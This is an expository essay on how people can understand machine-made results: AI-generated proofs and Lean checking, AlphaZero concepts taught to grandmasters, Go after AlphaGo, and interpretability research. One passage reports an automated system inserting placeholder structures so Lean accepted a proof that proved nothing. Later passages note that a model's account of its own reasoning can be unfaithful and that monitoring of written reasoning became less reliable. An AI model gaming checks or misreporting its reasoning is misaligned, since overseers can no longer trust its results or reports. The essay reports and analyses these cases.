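In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the *four-colour theorem*, and mathematicians had to decide how far to trust the computer's check. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

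The plan of the proof is fairly easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. If this map had a country with only three neighbours, removing that country would leave a smaller map, for which four colours would be enough. When the country goes back in, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for it, so the map didn't need five colours. Mathematicians call a pattern *reducible* if they can rule it out in this way. To prove the theorem, they need a list of reducible patterns and a proof that every map contains at least one of them.

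Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, and in 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had proved the four-colour theorem by dealing with each case. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with 1,936 larger groups of countries, which they later cut to 1,482. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check that all of them were reducible, and nobody could have repeated the work by hand.

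The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. He thought a proof had to be *surveyable*, so that a mathematician could read through it and follow it as a whole. He imagined a society of Martians in which a mathematical genius called Simon proves so many theorems that the others start to accept new ones because he says so. Tymoczko thought that trusting the computer was similar, and that knowledge of the theorem now depended partly on an experiment, like knowledge in physics.

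Paul Teller replied in 1980 that mathematicians survey a proof to check it, but a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken had changed the method of checking but not the concept of proof. Tyler Burge later questioned whether knowledge gained this way was experimental. Someone needs their eyes to read a proof in a journal, but their eyesight doesn't justify the theorem. Burge argued that people can rely on a computer in much the same way as they rely on another person's word or their own memory of an earlier step, without making the result experimental.

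Kempe's mistake supports Teller's view, since Kempe's proof was short enough for anyone in the field to survey and the error still went unnoticed for eleven years. But Teller and Burge were defending the claim that people can *know* the theorem through a computer, and knowing it doesn't require understanding it. Someone who knows the plan of the proof can explain why a finite list of patterns is enough for infinitely many maps, but their only explanation for why every pattern on the list is reducible is that the computer checked them.

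In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner finished checking a later version of the proof, which has 633 patterns, with Coq. Coq is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, does the final checking. They wrote the whole proof in this language, including the parts that people had read. Anyone who trusts the kernel and agrees that the theorem is correctly stated doesn't have to trust anything else.

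Referees had similar trouble with a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson produced in 1998, and were only 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof formally, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

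### What Thurston wanted from a proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubt. He also thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems was only one way to do it.

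Thurston had learned this from his own early success. In the 1970s, he proved many results about *foliations*, ways of filling a space with layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He thought there was still more to discover, but his papers assumed background that few readers had, and newcomers saw little left for them to do in a subject he seemed to be finishing. When he moved to another area, he spent much more time explaining how he thought about it. He published fewer proofs than he might have, but many other people could join in.

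By Thurston's standard, a computer-checked proof can be complete and still leave most of the work of understanding it undone. How much work remains depends on how far the proof is from what people already understand.

### The unit-distance disproof

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models, and people were able to understand it quickly. The proof concerns a problem from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

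A large square grid of *n* points spaced one unit apart has about 2*n* pairs of points one unit apart, because each point has four others at that distance and each pair contains two points. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each point has 12 others one unit away. Four are five steps along its row or column, and because 3² + 4² = 5², another eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. This gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids with carefully chosen spacings do better still, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed ε above zero, he expected the number of pairs to be less than *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* was large enough.

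The model found arrangements that break this limit. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the argument and published a simpler version. The nine mathematicians start from the fact that points on Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model used larger number systems, which form grids in many dimensions. In outline, the argument is:

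1. Choose a grid in many dimensions in which each point has several coordinates, and each coordinate is itself a point on a plane. The grid must have a large supply of steps that move every coordinate by exactly one unit.
2. Take all the grid points in a certain region. From any point that isn't too near the edge, each of these steps leads to another point in the region.
3. Keep only the first coordinate of every point. The result is a set of points on an ordinary plane, and each step still joins two points one unit apart.

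As the number of dimensions grows, the number of available steps grows fast enough to break the limit Erdős conjectured. In the simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive ε would refute the conjecture.

Daniel Litt, one of the nine, had checked the proof at OpenAI's request and soon convinced himself that it was correct. But the group did much more than check it. The model had used many prime numbers to get enough steps, and had to balance how many it used against other quantities. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough and that the balancing was unnecessary.

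Sawin could also explain why people had missed the construction. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to take larger and larger regions of one number system. Every system then gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there is no sign that changing the system would help. Sawin also considered a related problem, which asks how few different distances *n* points can have. There, each prime contributes much less while the obstacle stays about the same size, so the method runs into serious difficulty. He could therefore say what would happen if the proof or the problem changed, which is the test of being able to explain the proof.

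Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. This resembles description length, except that the reader already knows the subject. His first hint for this problem would be to look for a counterexample, an idea that had never occurred to him. He guessed the whole set would be fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in print. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's solution, although they would have had no particular reason to look.

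The proof was also short enough to attract readers. Victor Wang noted that the full argument takes only a few pages for a reader who knows graduate-level number theory, and that people might have been less willing to check a somewhat longer proof.

Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful for such problems than people had suspected, but it didn't supply the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Within weeks, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues cited the note in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), and Terence Tao published his own account of the constructions in July.

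### What a formal check confirms

Putting the same proof into a form that a computer could check was harder than reading it. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts in Lean, the proof assistant that most of these projects use. In the first, an automated system needed number theory that was missing from Lean's libraries, so it substituted placeholder structures, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Similarly, a programmer who had no definition of "prime" could write one that is true of every number, and Lean would then accept a proof that 8 is prime.

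Another team completed a formal version, but only by assuming the two deepest theorems the argument uses. Mathematicians had proved both long before, so the formal version is still good evidence that the argument works. The team listed the theorems as assumptions, so a reader can see exactly what the computer did not check, whereas the placeholders were more dangerous because they looked like part of the proof.

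Such gaps should become less common as the libraries grow. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a company's AI agents have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of checked code, or about 2,000 lines per page.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has proposed four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it rely on a fault in Lean? If a proof that 8 is prime used its own false definition of "prime", asking the third question would expose the problem, because the proof wouldn't match a statement written with the correct definition.

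Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests within about a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. A fault in one checker is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

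The checks are strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but none of the four questions addresses why it is true. Alpöge can't fully explain it yet. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports a footnote in which he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He has better grounds than many mathematicians for believing his theorem, but is much less able to explain it.

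People have started work on the explanation. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has published a draft guide to the methods in the proof. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

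### Results that people have yet to absorb

A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, has been public for longer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that the equations can break down. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time when an outside force pushes it. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would no longer describe the flow. Clay's statement of the problem allows an outside force. On 11 September the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

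The formal check seems sound. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had run the proof through checkers they built themselves, and that it passed (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*).

The written proof has been less useful. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was not written for humans, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

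People may also be studying a different proof from the one the computer checked. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

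The version without an outside force is also unsettled. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper claiming that the equations can break down in this case too, but they had not yet released numerical data that others need to check one of the main steps.

Checking a proof can involve even less understanding if the written explanation is secret. Mint reported that the five physicists who assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof confirmed that the Lean statement matched the problem. They published about a million lines of code but not the version in ordinary language, so other people had the formal proof without the explanation.

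On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results, and the company says it gave the model about 4,000 problems. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised another 14, leaving 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version at the time, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain mistakes.

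People had checked far fewer of these results than the computer had, and understood even fewer. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that these mathematicians asked AI companies to pay for work on understanding such results, and to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the results.

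Money may not be the main difficulty. Nine mathematicians worked on the unit-distance proof, which was short and used ideas that some of them already knew. If each of the 372 families needed as many people, the work would occupy more than 3,300 mathematicians, and some results might be out of date before anyone had studied them properly. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes a manuscript that claims to prove a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that a certain function has no zeros where the real part of the input is above 7/8. Six weeks later, Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis, which immediately implies the weaker result. Mathematicians no longer need the manuscript to know that the weaker result is true, but it might still help them understand why.

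## Can people learn what a superhuman game player has discovered?

A person can read the steps of a machine's proof to try to learn why it works, but a game-playing program usually gives only its moves. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) wrote in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody yet understood the general concept behind the move.

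DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many close matches between human chess concepts and the numbers inside its neural network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first version released in 2023).

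### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network estimates who will win from a position and which moves look promising. Its search uses these estimates to explore *lines*, which are possible sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines it had explored and rejected. They assumed that some concept usually accounts for the difference. For example, the chosen line might make White's pieces more active or avoid losing a piece.

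They also assumed that each concept corresponds to a *vector*, a list with one number for every unit in a layer of the network. A position's score is the sum of each unit's output multiplied by the matching number. Suppose that, in a layer of three units, a position on the chosen line produces the outputs 2, 5 and 1, and the corresponding position on the rejected line produces 4, 3 and 1. The vector (0, 1, 0) scores them 5 and 3. Schut and colleagues looked for vectors that score the chosen line higher at every step, and preferred vectors with small entries, which leaves most entries at zero. This is a *convex optimisation* problem, which a computer can solve reliably because any solution that no small change can improve is the best possible.

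To decide which layers to search, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions in which each layer's outputs varied. In one late layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, a difference of about five per cent. The positions showed no such difference before they entered the network. The extra directions suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games don't, though a direction need not correspond to a useful idea.

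Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas by starting from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version's expected score against the weaker one was about 61 per cent. They kept only the vectors that passed two tests.

The first was *teachability*. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the same vector favours AlphaZero's chosen line. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if the student learned more from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. For some concepts, after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on them as it would have after at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary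 training.

The second test was *novelty*. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the directions found in AlphaZero's games and from those found in human games. They kept the vector only if the AlphaZero version was always more accurate. The test measures whether a concept turns up in human games, so players might already know a concept that passes but rarely get to use it.

The teachability stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate vectors, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 175 of every 10,000.

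### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions of some kind. Each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

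| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The final puzzles were new, so they couldn't have improved by remembering earlier answers. Schut and colleagues had also divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, so any difference in difficulty would be due to chance.

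But four puzzles are very few for judging whether someone has learned a concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If studying the lines had made no difference, there would still be about a one in 18 chance that at least eight of the ten changes would be rises. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error, which indicates how far an average is likely to be off by luck, of 0.12. That would almost rule out chance, but the published counts imply that the standard error was at least 0.32. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

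It's less clear what the players learned. They may have learned the particular concepts, or only that AlphaZero's answers tend to look odd, in which case they would have searched longer for odd moves the second time. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level search for such moves anyway. They could have settled the question with a control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. They made this comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but did not repeat it with people.

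The study also doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn. Schut and colleagues filtered out any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, so the players never saw the ones that were likely to be hardest to teach. The figure of 97.6 per cent doesn't provide an estimate either, because many of the rejected vectors probably stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The search would also have missed any concept that isn't represented by a single vector.

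The result still counts against the strongest form of pessimism. The players had spent their lives on chess and could draw on centuries of accumulated knowledge, yet they seem to have learned something new from a dozen or so examples in a few hours.

### Moves that people can explain, and a concept they can't

One of the puzzles shows what kind of understanding this was. White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, the natural square. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour seems pointless until a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White has the better game after this trade because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

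A player who knows this can explain the bishop's detour by saying what would happen if the pawn had stayed at home. But the detour is only one instance of the concept. In another of its puzzles, White makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and admit that what exactly the two puzzles have in common may not be clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

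The player had become better at recognising a pattern that nobody could state, and had begun to grasp it in Strevens's sense. The familiar groups of pieces in Chase and Simon's experiments suggest that chess masters have always learned in much this way. A player who can only recognise the pattern may be unable to say why it works or when it will fail.

### Go since AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more people over a longer time. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to study more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that were new in a given situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

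*Computers and chess masters* describes two other studies that make AI a likely cause. In one, the quality of professional moves stayed fairly level until early 2017, when a free program like AlphaGo appeared. It then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained the most. In the other, players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so lack of access may not fully explain the difference.

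None of this shows whether the professionals understood their better moves. Since 2017, they have chosen the same moves as an AlphaGo-like program much more often, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that they may be copying its solutions and passing them on. The rise in new moves is compatible with copying, because a move that is new to the record of human games can still come from a program. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, such programs are now everywhere in serious study.

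Copying works best in the opening, where a player may reach a position they have prepared. By the middle of a game the position is nearly always new, so the player needs something more general. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how closely the parts of a position depend on one another, using KataGo, an open-source program that predicts which player will end up with each point on the board. They placed an extra stone at random, recorded how the predictions changed for each group of stones and each disputed area, and repeated this many times. If the predictions for many groups and areas changed together, the position had high *strategic tension*.

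In a position with low tension, a player can treat each fight separately, much as Simon's observer could treat each room of the building. When tension is high, one stone can affect several fights at once, so the position is further from being nearly decomposable. Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. It is greatest in the middle of the game, so memorised openings are unlikely to explain the whole change.

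Dates can't establish everything the study's title claims. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, and Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with earlier, much weaker programs. High tension also isn't in itself a sign of skill. Beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, because beginners leave local fights unsettled, and for most of the game random moves produce even more. Modern professionals' games are distinctive because their tension, like that in the strongest programs' games, has little to do with local fights.

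Cerioli and colleagues also checked whether the professionals had just copied the programs' habits. In tournaments between programs, moves tend to be far from the previous move, near the edge, and away from enemy stones. Since 2016 professionals have moved slightly the other way on all three measures. But Leela Zero, another superhuman program, has habits close to human ones, so professionals could have imitated it without changing much. Their mistakes are more informative. In evenly balanced positions, the professionals' error rate rises steadily until late in the middle game, while the tournament programs' rate stays low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter more entangled positions without learning to handle them as well as a program does.

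### New words for what machines know

Professionals could learn faster if a program gave its reasons. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now justify their actions in English. But a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the move, and English may have no word for the idea. Hewitt and colleagues think this lack of words is a general problem. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, and that each needs new words for the other's.

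A word makes a concept easier to use because it turns a long description into one chunk. Chess players say "fork" when one piece attacks two others, which saves them from describing the pattern every time. A word also combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything with the words they already have, given enough time, but argue that nobody could think or talk efficiently without short names for things.

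Another of their reasons concerns the researchers themselves. In 2017, OpenAI found a network unit whose output roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name suggests that the unit measures what people mean by sentiment, and an invented name would remind everyone that it might not.

A new name for a concept doesn't explain it, as Hewitt and colleagues also point out. Learners must already know enough to understand the concept, which is why Schut and colleagues chose world champions. Someone who had never played chess would gain very little from a word for the pattern that connects the bishop and queen puzzles.

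Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on Gemma, Google's language model. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and used pairs of better and worse responses to train only that word's list, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

The first new word replaced "ensure" in requests for long answers, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the required length with "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. The second new word was used to request variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Three random guesses would do better. The new word made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

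In both of these cases the model learned a human concept. Only the third experiment started from a concept of the model's own. Gemma scored its own responses to various requests, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "good" on the responses it had scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, they got an enthusiastic one in rich language. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused to give a recipe, citing safety. The training had never used the word with "not", so the word did combine with others as they had hoped.

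Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 for its "extremely good" responses and 3.2 for its "extremely not good" ones. The researchers learned that Gemma tends to score effusive answers highly and often gives refusals its lowest scores. They had to work this out by reading examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's lines, and ordinary English could already express the idea.

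## Can people understand the inside of a large neural network?

To find out what Gemma's new word meant, the researchers read the recipes it produced. They could also have looked inside the network, but people usually learn very little from reading its weights.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and that students can learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them and repeat every calculation, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

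The units have no labels, and labeling them one by one doesn't work well because most units respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) says this may be partly due to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts if their outputs are (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for tax law and (−0.5, −0.87) for Portugal. As long as only one concept comes up at a time, the pair of numbers identifies it. But the first unit alone can't distinguish tax law from Portugal, because its output is −0.5 for both.

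### The recipe and the result

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people may have to settle for understanding how a network learns. The arrangement of its units, the rule that adjusts its weights and the measure of error that the rule reduces can all be described in a few pages. The trained weights may have no short description, because they contain what the network learned from its examples.

Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out much that matters. Lillicrap and Kording expect recognising objects to be just as hard to summarise, because the world is full of separate facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but nobody could work this out from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording also reported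 that researchers could not easily shrink networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is far too many to read as an explanation.

Knowing how a network was trained answers some questions about its behavior. An engineer can predict that a network trained only on daytime photographs will do badly on photographs taken at night, and knows to add some to the training set. But this knowledge doesn't explain why a particular network mistook a particular cat for a dog. To find out whether different training photographs would have prevented the mistake, the engineer would usually have to train the network again.

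The argument about balloons also leaves open the possibility that people can understand how a network uses facts. Nobody can compress the facts themselves, but the network may use them in a simple way. For example, a telephone directory has no short description, but anyone can explain how to look up a number in it.

### A network that adds on a clock

The clearest success so far is with a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

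A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network turns the numbers into rotations instead. On a 12-hour clock, its method for 9 + 5 would be:

1. Turn each number into the position of a hand. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Two numbers record each position: the height of the hand's tip above the centre (the cosine of the angle) and its distance to the right (the sine). For a hand of length 1, nine o'clock is (0, −1) and five o'clock is (−0.87, 0.5).
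2. Combine the two rotations. The new height is the product of the heights minus the product of the distances, or 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The new distance is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is two o'clock.
3. Score every possible answer by turning the hand back that many hours and taking its height. Turning it back two hours brings it to the top, which scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and the answer 8 scores −1.

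The right answer wins, but not by much. With 113 positions on the dial, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network gets round this by using several dials that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second hand that moves 150 degrees for each hour would be enough to separate the answers:

| Hours away from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
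|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 30-degree dial | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the 150-degree dial | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer now gets only half the score of the right one. Nanda and colleagues found five such speeds, or *frequencies*, in their network.

They tested the explanation by changing the network. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced its output scores with a formula that used only the five frequencies, and its error on new pairs of numbers fell by about four fifths. They had explained the network, because they could predict what a change would do.

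With this explanation, Nanda and colleagues could also work out why the network improved so late in training. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the examples, a delayed jump which researchers call *grokking*. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the clock method had been growing steadily alongside the memorised answers, even though the improvement looked like a sudden insight. Accuracy jumped when training, which constantly pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers.

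According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's description length usually falls during grokking. This makes sense if one general method replaces thousands of separate answers, and that change would also make the finished network easier to explain than the half-trained one.

The researchers could recognise the method only because they knew *Fourier analysis*, which breaks a repeating pattern into simple waves. Park thinks people usually miss the importance of this prior knowledge. Someone who did not know about sines and cosines could have studied the network's roughly 226,000 weights for years and seen repeating patterns without recognising the method.

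Even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers changed the training settings and produced networks that added in qualitatively different ways. As its title suggests, the study looks for a more abstract method that those networks share.

### Features and circuits in large models

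Large language models have far more weights, and nobody can say in one line what they do. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in 2024. They trained a *replacement model* to imitate part of this model using 30 million *features* instead of the original units. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a single idea, such as Texas. Only a few features are active at once.

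*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes how the researchers follow the computation step by step for a single *prompt*, the text a user gives the model. They discard weak connections and group features with similar roles. This leaves a *circuit*, a set of connected features that accounts for part of the answer.

For example, Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the route through Texas is only part of the mechanism. Other researchers later found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ADAG*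 (2026).

The list of state capitals that the Dallas circuit relies on can't be compressed, any more than a telephone directory can. But a person can understand how the circuit gets from city to state to capital, and can predict the effect of changing one of those steps.

Circuits can also reveal a method that would be hard to guess from the answer. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another group works out that the total ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they lead to 95. The features for 6 and 9 also helped Haiku predict when a journal had published its volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as their explanation implied.

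When researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to describe addition from human writing, and had learned to add separately. A model's account of how it works is therefore weak evidence of what happened inside it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable.

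Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In one less successful case, Haiku had to choose a question for a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and it picked one about chest pain. This is a good question because it helps tell heart failure from a blocked artery. But the researchers couldn't tell from the circuit whether Haiku had compared the two conditions or had simply connected heart trouble with chest pain.

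A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to get an overall picture of how a model responds to one prompt, and longer to test that picture. The result may not apply to a different prompt. Lindsey and colleagues write that an accurate account of even a simple answer seems to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and that their own explanations nearly always leave something out.

### Turning activity into words

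Newer tools produce output that people can read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two language models. One receives an *activation*, the list of numbers a network produces at some point in its work, and describes it in words. The other tries to rebuild the list from the words alone. The researchers train them together, so that the descriptions improve as the rebuilt lists get closer to the originals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an advance on features and circuits, which people have to interpret.

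The method can describe any activation from the part of the network it was trained on. How closely the rebuilt list matches the original indicates how much of the activation the words preserve. Whatever the second model can't rebuild remains unexplained.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because two models that train together could develop a private code. If both used "harbour" to mean arithmetic, the second could rebuild the list perfectly, but a human reader would think the network was processing something about ships. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the method and describes a related problem. If the description mentions dogs while the network is reading a baking recipe, the description is probably wrong, but the post doesn't call it false because nobody can rule out that something to do with dogs played a part in the computation.

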